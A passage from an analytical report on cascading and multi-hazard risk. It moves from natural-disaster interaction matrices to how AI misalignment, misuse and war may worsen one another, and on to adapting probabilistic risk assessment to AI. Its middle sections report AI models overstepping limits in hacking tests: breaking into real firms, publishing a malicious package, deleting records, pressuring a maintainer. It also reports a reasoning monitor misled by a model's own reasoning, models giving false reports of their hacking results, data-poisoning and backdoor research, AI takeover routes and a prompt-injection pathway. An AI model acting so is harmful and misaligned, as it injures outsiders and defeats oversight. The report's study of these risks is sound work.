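Gill and Malamud report an argument by Warner Marzocchi and colleagues that modelling interactions matters more for a forecast over hours or days than for one over decades. A long record of tsunamis already includes those triggered by earthquakes, so an estimate of the yearly chance of a tsunami based on that record already accounts for the effect of earthquakes.

In an invented example, a coast has had 40 large offshore earthquakes and 10 tsunamis in 1,000 years, and 8 of the tsunamis came within an hour of one of the earthquakes. The long-term chance of a tsunami is 1% a year. That figure already includes the eight that followed earthquakes, so adding a separate 0.8% for them would count them twice. The chance of a tsunami is about one in a million in an ordinary hour, but in the hour after a large offshore earthquake it is 8 in 40, or 20%, which is about 175,000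 times as high. Japan's weather agency used this link on 11 March 2011, when it issued its first tsunami forecast three minutes after the earthquake.

The argument applies only to how often the secondary hazard occurs, because the long record includes the triggered events but not the extra harm they do by arriving together. Gill and Malamud add that even in a long-term study it is important to know how closely one hazard follows another. At Fukushima Daiichi, an analyst with a perfect estimate of tsunami frequency could not have known from it that the plant would already have lost grid power when the water came.

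Marzocchi's point also depends on having a long record of a process that changes slowly. Developers replace AI systems every few months, so an analyst of AI failures would have no such record and would need to model the links even for a long-term estimate.

### From pairs to chains

Readers can trace a chain of hazards through the matrix by hand. In 1976, a magnitude 7.5 earthquake in Guatemala triggered more than 10,000 landslides, some of which blocked rivers and caused floods. To trace this chain, a reader starts in the earthquake row, finds the landslide column, then moves to the landslide row and finds the flood column. Some chains loop back to where they started. For example, a flood can erode the foot of a slope, which can then slide and dam the river, and the dam can cause another flood. Tracing by hand becomes impractical when there are many events and loops.

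In *Exploring the Space of Possibilities in Cascading Disasters with Catastrophe Dynamics*, Mignan and Wang (2020) calculate chains of events from a matrix of one-step probabilities, A. The number in row i and column j is the chance that event i leads directly to event j. Each row adds up to at most 1, and the remainder is the chance that the chain stops at event i.

Multiplying A by itself gives A², which contains the chance of getting from one event to another in exactly two steps. A³ does the same for three steps, and so on. Adding up all the powers gives the average number of times a chain that starts with event i will visit event j:

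N = I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It counts the event that starts the chain. The shortcut on the right is the matrix version of 1 + a + a² + … = 1/(1 − a), which holds for any number a between 0 and 1.

An earthquake can lead to a flood (Mignan and Wang count tsunamis as floods), and a flood can cause critical infrastructure, such as a dam or a chemical plant, to fail. An infrastructure failure can bring down a network, such as the power grid or a railway, and a network failure can cause another infrastructure failure. All four links occur in the disasters that Mignan and Wang studied. They describe the first three in Japan in 2011, where the earthquake led to the tsunami, the tsunami to the nuclear accident, and the accident to blackouts. The fourth comes from the 2008 earthquake in Wenchuan, China, where trains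 derailed and tanks collapsed.

If every link has a probability of 0.5, A is:

| From ↓ to → | Earthquake | Flood | Infrastructure failure | Network failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Flood | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Infrastructure failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Network failure | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The formula then gives N:

| From ↓ to → | Earthquake | Flood | Infrastructure failure | Network failure |
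|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Flood | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Infrastructure failure | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Network failure | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

The 0.33 in the top row is the expected number of infrastructure failures after an earthquake. The chain reaches infrastructure in two steps with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. From there, it has a 0.25 probability of passing through the network and back to infrastructure. This loop adds 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625, at the fourth step, about 0.016 at the sixth, and so on, so the total approaches 0.33. Without the link from networks back to infrastructure, the total would be 0.25.

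These are average numbers of failures. The chance that an earthquake causes at least one infrastructure failure is still 0.25, because the loop can only add repeat failures after infrastructure has already failed. The harm from these repeats depends on whether they damage something new, such as a second chemical plant, or a plant that is already ruined.

The effect of the loop depends heavily on the strength of the links:

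| Probability of every link | Infrastructure failures without the loop | With the loop | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.099 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 96% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 4.26 | 426% |

If the two links in the loop have probabilities p and q, the loop multiplies the expected number of failures by 1/(1 − pq). An analyst can ignore weak loops with little loss of accuracy. For strong loops, a small error in the probabilities changes the estimate a lot, and these loops also have the fewest cases to learn from.

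The matrix also lets an analyst compare improvements. With every link at 0.5, removing the link from networks back to infrastructure would lower the expected infrastructure failures from 0.33 to 0.25. Halving the chance that a flood damages the infrastructure, perhaps with a higher sea wall, would lower them to 0.17, so the loop is not necessarily the best place to spend money. But the sea wall helps only against floods, whereas a sturdier network would help no matter what started the chain.

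### What Mignan and Wang found in 29 disasters

Mignan and Wang first tried the formula on 24 invented patterns of links among ten events. Chains connected many more pairs of events than the direct links did, and some events recurred more often than their direct links would suggest. This amplification occurred where an event could trigger itself or where two routes led to the same event, as when an earthquake cuts the power both directly and by causing a flood. They note that the extra routes may add little to the overall risk, because a chain becomes less probable with every step.

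They then defined 19 types of event, 11 natural and 8 caused by people, and wrote 29 historical disasters as chains of these events. In their chain for Hurricane Katrina in 2005, a windstorm led to a flood, the flood led to the failure of the levees, and the levee failure led to the loss of electricity and telephones. Rescue and medical care then broke down, and looting followed. They put the same probability in the cell for every link that appeared in at least one of the 29 disasters, and zero in every other cell.

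Network failure and business interruption amplified the chains most. More types of event could trigger these two than any others, and more of the shortest routes between events passed through them. They also connected natural hazards to technological and social ones. A storm or an earthquake rarely causes an economic crisis directly, but it can cut the power, which stops factories. Among the events that start chains, earthquakes and network failures amplified them most. Disease appeared at the end of chains regardless of what started them. Chains seldom led back to natural hazards.

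The finding about networks is plausible, and it fits the accidents at Kocaeli and Fukushima, where the loss of power caused much of the damage. But it partly reflects how Mignan and Wang drew their categories. "Network failure" covers transport, water, gas, electricity and cyberattacks, and "business interruption" covers industry, farming and tourism. Such broad categories tend to have more links than a narrow one like "geomagnetic storm". They also chose disasters known for their long or peculiar chains, so their sample can show which links are possible, but not how often a disaster turns into a cascade.

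### What the calculation leaves out

The most important simplification is that Mignan and Wang gave every link the same probability, 0.1, for their figures. They call this value ad hoc, since no database was large enough to estimate the real ones. Taken literally, it would mean that only one windstorm in 100,000 follows the path they describe for Katrina. It also gives rare links the same weight as common ones. After the 1994 earthquake in Northridge, California, landslides led to an outbreak of Valley fever, a lung infection. Mignan and Wang call this link extremely rare, but they give it the same probability as the link from floods to network failures. The link from earthquakes to volcanic eruptions, which scientists dispute, also gets 0.1. Mignan and Wang expect the uniform value to have little effect on their main conclusions, and they are probably right about the ranking of networks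 and businesses, but the sizes of the effects have no meaning outside the example.

For the real disasters, they added up only the first three steps. In the four-event example, the second infrastructure failure comes at the fourth step, so a three-step sum would leave it out. The omission hardly matters with links of 0.1, but with links of 0.5 the sum would omit most of the loop's effect.

A and N also cannot represent joint causes. Suppose that on a given slope, rain triggers a landslide 2% of the time, a wildfire does so 1% of the time, and rain on burnt ground does so 40% of the time. A contains the 2% and the 1% but not the 40%, because the chance of the next event depends only on the current one, so an earlier fire makes no difference once the rain comes. An analyst can add "rain on a burnt slope" as a separate event, but 19 types of event make 171 pairs, and few have any data. This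 gap is serious for Natech accidents. At Kocaeli the fires were so destructive because the same earthquake had cut off the water. N gives the average number of fires and the average number of water failures, but not how often the two happen together.

Mignan and Wang also left out events that prevent others, because the entries in matrix A are probabilities and cannot be negative. For example, the explosion at Fukushima's Unit 1 may have prevented one at Unit 2, but A cannot represent this effect.

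Each link also counts as one step, whether it takes minutes, like a tsunami, or months, like an economic crisis, so N does not show how long anyone has to intervene. The links change over the years too. The 1755 Lisbon earthquake started fires by knocking over candles, while an earthquake in a modern city is more likely to start them by breaking gas pipes. The solar storm of 1859 set off no cascade, but Mignan and Wang expect that the same storm would cause widespread blackouts today. A probability taken from old disasters may therefore be wrong even if the count is accurate.

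These simplifications matter most for compound AI failures when the event is armed conflict. In the matrix, the only one of the 19 event types that leads to conflict is conflict itself, because of the path from the attacks of 11 September 2001 to the invasion of Iraq. Mignan and Wang conclude that no other chain of single links is likely to lead to war, and that wars are more likely to come from an accumulation of many events. But their coding made this result almost inevitable. Their table mentions the drought that preceded the Syrian civil war and the 1923 Tokyo earthquake as a distant contributor to the Second World War, but they classed both wars as outcomes with several causes and so left these links out of the matrix. The empty cells are therefore not evidence that disasters have no part in starting wars, and an analyst could use the matrix to study what a war sets off but not what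 makes one more likely.

### Simulation and the tools of 2025 and 2026

Simulation avoids several of these problems because it follows one possible history at a time instead of averaging over all of them. Arnaud Mignan first designed the Generic Multi-Risk framework, or GenMR, for a European research project that ran from 2010 to 2013. According to *Rationale*, his company Mignan Risk Analytics' introduction to the software, GenMR has a matrix of conditional probabilities at its core. The computer generates a year of events, some of which may coincide by chance. After each event, it uses the matrix to draw any events that follow. It then adds up the losses and repeats this for many simulated years. The results show the average loss per year and the chance that a year's losses will exceed any given amount.

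The program records the events in each simulated year, so it can take earlier ones into account. For example, it can make a building more likely to collapse in an aftershock if the main earthquake has already cracked it. It can also vary the probabilities with the seasons. In principle, it can count how often a fire and a water failure occur in the same disaster, which is not possible with N. However, someone has to supply many more probabilities, including those for combinations of events.

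To find these numbers, Mignan and his colleagues have held workshops in which experts imagined plausible chains of events, and they have drawn on past disasters, as in the study of 29. For oil and gas sites, they counted chains in a database of severe energy accidents. This third method is the closest to measurement because it compares many similar plants.

For most of its history, GenMR was only a series of incomplete prototypes. In autumn 2025, Mignan's company began to develop it as a free software package, with money from the SCOR Foundation, which belongs to a reinsurance group. The plan was to build the virtual landscape and the individual hazards first and add the interactions in a later version. The SCOR Foundation's *A Generic Multi-Risk (GenMR) Open-Source Platform to Model Compound Catastrophes* (2026) describes a workshop the foundation held on the project in Zurich in March 2026.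 Mignan's *Tutorial 2*, updated in April 2026, still lists some hazards as missing. Practical guides are due in autumn 2027.

*Software package and user guide for multi-hazard and multi-risk scenario generation* (2025), from the European project MYRIAD-EU, describes a broader open-source toolkit with a web interface and an add-on for mapping software. Users can explore how a disaster's effects spread from one sector to another and test measures to limit them. The toolkit accepts descriptive as well as numerical assessments, so a region that lacks probabilities can still use it.

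These projects make it easier to run a multi-hazard analysis without writing software, but data is still scarce. Mignan Risk Analytics acknowledges that there are too few records for statistical inference and that past catastrophes cover only a small fraction of what could happen. GenMR is meant to make up for the missing data with physical principles and "reasoned imagination". For floods and earthquakes, physics limits what an expert can reasonably imagine. Water runs downhill, for example, and a tank of known weight floats at a known depth. Mignan and Wang found that the most important links run through businesses, governments and crowds, where no comparable limits apply.

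## How can misalignment, misuse and armed conflict worsen one another?

Two philosophers have argued in detail that several AI harms, each survivable on its own, could combine into a catastrophe. Their arguments depend mostly on links through governments, markets and public trust, for which hazard scientists have the least data. The philosophers also say little about how war affects AI systems, so the links between misalignment, misuse and armed conflict need separate evidence.

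### The polycrisis argument

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks the argument into three claims:

- **Harms:** AI will cause harm in several distinct ways.
- **Interaction:** Together, these harms will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
- **Catastrophe:** The combined harm will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and so would a permanent dictatorship.

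The harms on Bales's list include AI-assisted cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance, new weapons, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth. To give a sense of scale, he cites the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's health service £92 million. Misalignment is a small part of the list, as one source of accidents. Bales assumes that nobody builds an AI agent with limitless goals and that no single government or company dominates the world, so the catastrophe he describes could start without a superintelligent machine.

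The interaction claim is that harms do more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales gives a few examples of harmful pairs, such as hackers stealing and spreading the knowledge needed to make weapons. His main argument is that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which weakens the state. Frequent attacks use up the money and staff that other problems need, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people who can protect themselves have less reason to act, and disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong. An engineer would call this the loss of a shared safety barrier, like the water supply at Kocaeli.

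Bales describes three routes from there to catastrophe. A few people or states could gain extreme power. Humans could gradually hand control to AI systems, because any group that refused would lose out to its competitors. Finally, AI systems could seize power. Bales thinks a takeover would be easier in a society already weakened by the other harms, so a less capable or less ambitious system might succeed. In multi-hazard terms, the other harms would amplify misalignment.

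The strongest objection, which Bales himself raises in footnotes, is that harms can also weaken one another. A dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, governments might use AI to become more capable, and a polycrisis might make people warier of AI. Bales replies that he is studying scenarios that go badly wrong, where he expects damaging interactions to dominate. He also doubts that wariness would help much if society could no longer act on it.

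That reply is reasonable, given that Bales describes his aim as listing the ways a mission could fail. But it can't show that AI harms are superadditive on balance, because he has set aside the scenarios in which they are not. Natech accidents give the objection some support, since several led to stricter safety rules. Bales's argument does support his actual claim, which is only that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study.

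### Accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which a superintelligent system causes abruptly, with an "accumulative" one, and focuses on the latter. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken economic, political and military systems over years, until a further event causes an irreversible collapse. That event may be modest, just as a small earthquake can bring down a hillside already soaked by rain.

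Her hypothetical example is set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents at once. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation make it hard to restore order, and small faults in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications become large ones in the turmoil. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars. The example illustrates the kind of chain she has in mind, in which misuse starts the collapse, malfunctioning systems worsen it, and war comes at the end.

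One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and that Covid showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. Covid does illustrate how trouble spreads, but it is a poor example of a collapse without recovery. Connections also bring help, as when foreign crews came to put out the refinery fire at Kocaeli. A collapse would be permanent only if help failed everywhere at once, as it does in Kasirzadeh's scenario because the attack hits three continents together.

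The other objection, that nobody could track or predict so many small disruptions, is harder to answer. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic, and that a network of regulators could watch for danger signs, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. But she acknowledges that researchers still have to build and validate the models, and that the early warning signs are an open question. Engineers can draw a fragility curve for a tank because they can measure ground acceleration, but Kasirzadeh leaves open how anyone would set the thresholds for a society.

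### Six links and three grades of evidence

A matrix of misalignment, misuse and armed conflict has six off-diagonal cells, each for a link from one event to another. The evidence for each link has one of three grades. A link is "observed" if one event has affected the other in a documented case outside a test. It is "experimental" if researchers have produced the effect, or an important part of it, in a test. Otherwise it is only "argued".

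The grade applies only to the link between the events. Wars and AI misuse are both well documented, but that is not evidence that one affects the other.

| Row affects column | Misalignment | Misuse | Armed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misalignment** | – | Impedance: observed, but weak. Amplification: argued. | Triggering or increased probability: argued. |
| **Misuse** | Triggering: experimental. Increased probability: experimental. | – | Increased probability: argued. |
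| **Armed conflict** | Increased probability: argued. | Increased probability: observed. | – |

Misalignment, misuse and armed conflict could each worsen the other two, which makes six possible effects. Three of them are supported only by argument: the effect of misalignment on armed conflict, the effect of misuse on armed conflict, and the effect of armed conflict on misalignment. None of the six has enough evidence to justify a probability.

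### Tampering with training data

Misuse can trigger misalignment if someone corrupts a model's training data. The model then acts in ways its developers did not intend, although the saboteur may have intended them.

Developers screen training data for harmful material, but harmless-looking data can pass the screen and still do damage. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write data that would make a small research model misaligned, and let Claude practise against a safety screen. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

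Adding clean data isn't a reliable defence either. Clarke and colleagues (November 2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that poisoned data with little effect alone can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean, contrasting data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. The contrast plausibly teaches the model when to misbehave and when not to. The circuit that closed the cooling valves in Fukushima's Unit 1 was also a sensible precaution that made things worse in the wrong conditions.

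The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had already suggested in October 2025, after joint work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, that data poisoning may be easier than people had believed. These experiments are good evidence that the mechanism works, but weaker evidence that it would work on a large commercial model. The studies by Balcells Obeso and Clarke used small models, and a real saboteur would also have to get the poisoned data into a company's training set.

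The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 may look like an observed case of misuse causing misalignment. Hackers took about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record. Futurism's November report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal called the hijacking of Binance's own tool the attack's only novelty.

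The hijacked tool acted against Binance's wishes, but it seems to have followed the attackers' instructions rather than pursued an aim of its own. The theft is therefore better evidence of misuse than of a link from misuse to misalignment. But it does show that attackers can use a company's own AI against it, even if they bring no AI themselves.

### When testers told models to attack

Misuse might also make misalignment more likely by giving a model a harmful task. The best evidence comes from security tests in which professionals gave models instructions a criminal might give.

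In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a computer to retrieve a secret piece of data. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The filters that normally block hacking requests were off, as is standard in such tests.

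In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number for the registration, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It uploaded three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

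Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. The model then downloaded user data and deleted records. A third model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped attacking when it realised its mistake, but this may have been luck, because it usually continued when researchers re-ran it from earlier points in the record.

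Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and had been reckless about the possible harm. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, its behaviour changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

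The UK AISI had a similar incident in July, after deliberately giving Mythos 5 internet access with the hacking filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions in nine of 43 runs that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that this caused no real-world harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test with other providers' models and found similar results.

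It is less clear that the order to attack brought out the misalignment. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe. This fits the idea that attack tasks are unusually risky, but the comparison isn't fair, because a model without internet access can't break into a real company whatever its task. Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack. That reassurance doesn't extend to use by criminals, who do give such instructions.

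The incidents also include a small example of an accident that disables its own barrier. Anthropic tested its monitors and found that its filters for hacking requests would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. A different monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed Mythos 5, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. The same reasoning that kept the attack going would have kept the monitor from catching it, much as a flood can break a tank and submerge the dike meant to contain the spill.

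### Does misalignment make misuse harder?

Misalignment could impede misuse, because a system that ignores its developers may ignore criminals too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make this argument in *Misalignment or misuse?* about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses humans at practically every intellectual task. To seize power with the help of an AGI, a person would need it to follow a long plan reliably, which a badly misaligned AGI would not do. Catastrophic misuse therefore seems to require an AGI that is at least partly aligned, so success in alignment may reduce the risk from misalignment while increasing the risk of misuse.

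Developers currently train models on human ratings of their answers, and researchers can also alter a model's internal activity to make it, for example, more honest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that both methods make a model more useful and easier to steer for everyone, including malicious people. They argue the same about corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from outside, which many safety researchers want. Whoever gains control of a corrigible system can use that property to give it a new purpose.

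Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which should make a well-aligned model harder to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that users regularly find ways around the refusals, and that a small amount of further training can remove them. They add that a model without training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous to begin with. Their reply is convincing for models that anyone can download and retrain, but weaker for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can add filters and watch for abuse. Even there, the developer itself could misuse the model, or a government could force it to.

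There is some observed evidence of misalignment impeding misuse, though not in a catastrophic case. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. According to Anthropic's account, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. These false reports slowed the attackers but did not stop them, and they count as misalignment only in the broad sense that the user didn't intend them.

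This sort of unreliability is clearly not enough to prevent misuse today. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.

Other kinds of misalignment, such as recklessness, could make misuse more harmful. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, the models showed no sign of pursuing goals beyond their assigned exercises, but their reckless actions affected outsiders. A criminal who used such a model to attack one company might succeed and also damage 15 others. That would be amplification, but it is an inference from tests in which nobody intended harm.

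Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that alignment comes in degrees, and that partial alignment could be "the worst of both worlds", good enough for misuse but not for safety. The effect of misalignment on misuse therefore seems to depend on the kind of misalignment. For example, a model that fabricates results hinders the people misusing it, but one that pursues its task regardless of the consequences may serve them well and harm everyone else.

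### What war does to misuse and safety work

War gives people reasons to misuse AI that they would not have in peacetime. Grey and Segerie mention a deepfake video (a realistic fake made with AI) in which Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy appeared to surrender. It came out in March 2022, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, and would have made no sense without the war. The relation is increased probability rather than triggering, because somebody still had to decide to make the video.

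Much of the state-linked misuse in the news is not evidence that armed conflict worsens misuse. Anthropic attributed the cyberattack it announced in November 2025 to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, and the FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft, but neither was part of an armed conflict, and spying and theft also happen in peacetime.

The link from conflict to misuse also depends on how misuse is defined. Armies deliberately use AI to harm their enemies, and if all such use counted as misuse, the link would be true by definition. The link is informative only if misuse in wartime means something narrower, such as deceiving civilians or breaking the laws of war. The Zelenskyy video counts as misuse under this narrower definition.

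In theory, war could worsen misalignment by making rivals race to build powerful AI. If two sides each fear that the other will get it first, both have a reason to skip safety work, which makes them more likely to deploy a misaligned system. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this race mathematically, with several teams competing to build a powerful AI system. In the model, a team that skimps on safety is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins.

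The teams' behaviour depends partly on a number from 0 to 1 called enmity. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to build a safe system as to build one itself, while at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The danger can increase with more teams, more enmity and, less obviously, better information about the other teams' progress. A war would presumably push enmity towards 1, since each side would see the other's victory as a disaster.

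The model shows that the argument is consistent, but it isn't evidence that wars have this effect. Companies also race in peacetime. Anthropic supports a coordinated and verifiable slowdown of AI development, partly to give safety research time to keep up, which suggests that at least one competitor feels pressure to race. We can't infer from this how much worse a war would make that pressure.

The racing argument also assumes that the skipped tests would have caught the problem. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. More time might have led someone to think of such an exercise, but repeating the existing tests would not have helped. If tests would miss a problem, cutting them adds less risk than the racing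 argument implies.

War could also have the opposite effect, because shelling, blockades and power cuts could slow the construction of advanced systems or shut down existing ones. Nobody seems to have worked out whether this impedance would outweigh the effect of racing. It would probably depend on where the fighting was, because a distant war might speed up development without damaging any data centres.

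### Could an AI failure start a war?

A misaligned military system could start a war directly, for example by falsely reporting an attack. An AI adviser could also make war more likely by recommending escalation more often than the government intended. Researchers have studied the second possibility by putting language models into simulated crises.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about subjects such as military escalation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. These models are old now, but the finding matters because a ministry that replaced one model with another might change its advice on war without noticing.

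In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play rival leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under severe pressure. All-out nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely.

These war games make it more plausible that a model would recommend escalation, but they don't show that misalignment can lead to war. The escalation may not have been unintended, because a model that plays an aggressive leader convincingly may be doing what the researcher asked. A real government would also have to follow the model's advice. And since people may also behave recklessly when they know the missiles are imaginary, the results need to be compared with those of human players in the same game before we can conclude much about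 AI in particular.

The argument that misuse leads to war has even less support. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack leads to blackouts and unrest before any fighting starts. Bales notes that terrorist attacks could make groups suspicious of each other. A more direct route would be for a government to mistakenly blame a rival state for an attack by criminals and retaliate. In each case, several other things have to go wrong before war starts, so misuse is better described as raising the probability of war than as triggering it.

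### Whether the two risks rise together

If aligned systems are easier to misuse, misalignment and misuse might tend not to occur together. But racing would make both more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept both arguments, which are compatible because the first is about the effect of alignment and the second is about the effect of racing.

Let M be a severe failure from misalignment, U a severe case of misuse, and R the intensity of the race between developers. The earlier test for positive dependence was whether P(M and U) is greater than P(M) × P(U). The difference between them can be split into two parts:

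P(M and U) − P(M) × P(U) = average of [P(M and U | R) − P(M | R) × P(U | R)] + covariance of P(M | R) and P(U | R)

The first part compares possible worlds with the same intensity of racing. If Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right, worlds with better alignment methods have less misalignment and more misuse, so this part is negative. The second part compares more intense races with less intense ones. Racing raises both probabilities, so they tend to rise and fall together, which makes this part positive. The sign of the total depends on which part is larger, and no published data can settle that.

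The negative part may be smaller than it looks, because the trade-off applies only within a single system. When many models are in use, criminals could misuse an obedient model from one company in the same week that another company's badly aligned model goes wrong.

The distinction between misalignment and misuse matters when choosing safety measures, because better alignment methods could reduce misalignment but leave people more exposed to misuse. Measures that slow an AI race should reduce both risks, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call such measures "uniform improvements". They suggest that independent risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm and checks on who is buying access may also reduce both. They are less sure about publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Publication lets more people misuse the model, but it also helps independent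 safety researchers and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies.

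## What have AI risk assessments borrowed from engineering so far?

Since 2025, several research groups have adapted risk assessment methods from engineering to AI. Most of these methods can show how one step in an accident makes the next one more likely. They are weaker at showing how one hazard changes the probability of another, or how a single event can disable a barrier that protects against several accidents. Bayesian networks can represent both effects, but they need probabilities that nobody has measured.

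### PRA for AI

The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a research organisation, has adapted the nuclear industry's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to general-purpose AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and a spreadsheet workbook for applying it. The workbook was in early user testing when the paper was published.

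A nuclear engineer can start from a list of parts and their failure rates. No such list exists for an AI model, because nobody can divide it neatly into components that fail separately. Assessors instead work through a taxonomy of the system's "aspects", which has four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning or acting without supervision
- domain knowledge, such as cybersecurity or biology
- affordances, meaning what the system's surroundings let it do, such as the tools and accounts it can use
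- impact domains, meaning the people, institutions and ecosystems it could harm

For each aspect, the assessors imagine the highest plausible level, hold everything else fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They look for harm from competence, where the system does something harmful well, and from incompetence, where it fails at something useful. This distinction differs from the one between misuse and misalignment, because a system that skilfully pursues the wrong aim is both competent and misaligned.

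The assessors then trace pathways from an aspect to a harm. They work forwards, as in an event tree, and backwards from the harm to whatever made it possible. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate a pathway with an AI assistant that looks up documents before it answers:

| Element of the pathway | Example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The assistant can add outside documents to its knowledge base. |
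| First hazard | An attacker slips in a document that contains hidden instructions. |
| Intermediate step | The assistant processes the document and stores it. |
| Propagation | During a routine query, the assistant retrieves the document and follows the instructions. |
| Final hazard | The assistant forwards sensitive data to an outsider. |
| Impact domain | People's privacy and security |

An assessor working backwards would start with the leak and ask what it required. The assistant had to be able to send data out and had to treat stored text as instructions. The company could put a barrier at either point.

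### Bands instead of point probabilities

New kinds of AI accident have no historical failure rates, so the assessors choose from broad bands of likelihood and severity. Most likelihood bands cover a factor of ten. The six severity bands run from at least one death or $10 million in damage to more than 500 million deaths. A table converts each pair of likelihood and severity bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

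For the poisoned document, suppose there is a 20% chance that someone plants one in a given year, a 30% chance that the assistant then follows it, and a 50% chance that the resulting leak costs $20 million. Multiplying these gives 3%, which falls in the probability band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Combined with the lowest severity band, that gives a risk level of 4.

If a war then raises the chance of someone planting a document to 80%, the overall probability rises to 12%. That is four times as high and one band up, but the risk level is still 4. For damage of $7 billion, the same change would raise the level from 6 to 7. Bands avoid false precision, but they can hide a large effect of one hazard on another.

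### How far the multi-hazard idea reaches

Wisakanto and colleagues list multi-hazard assessment among the strengths of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) and call it particularly relevant to AI, but their method includes only parts of it. Within a single pathway, assessors estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, so the estimates can account for one event making the next more likely.

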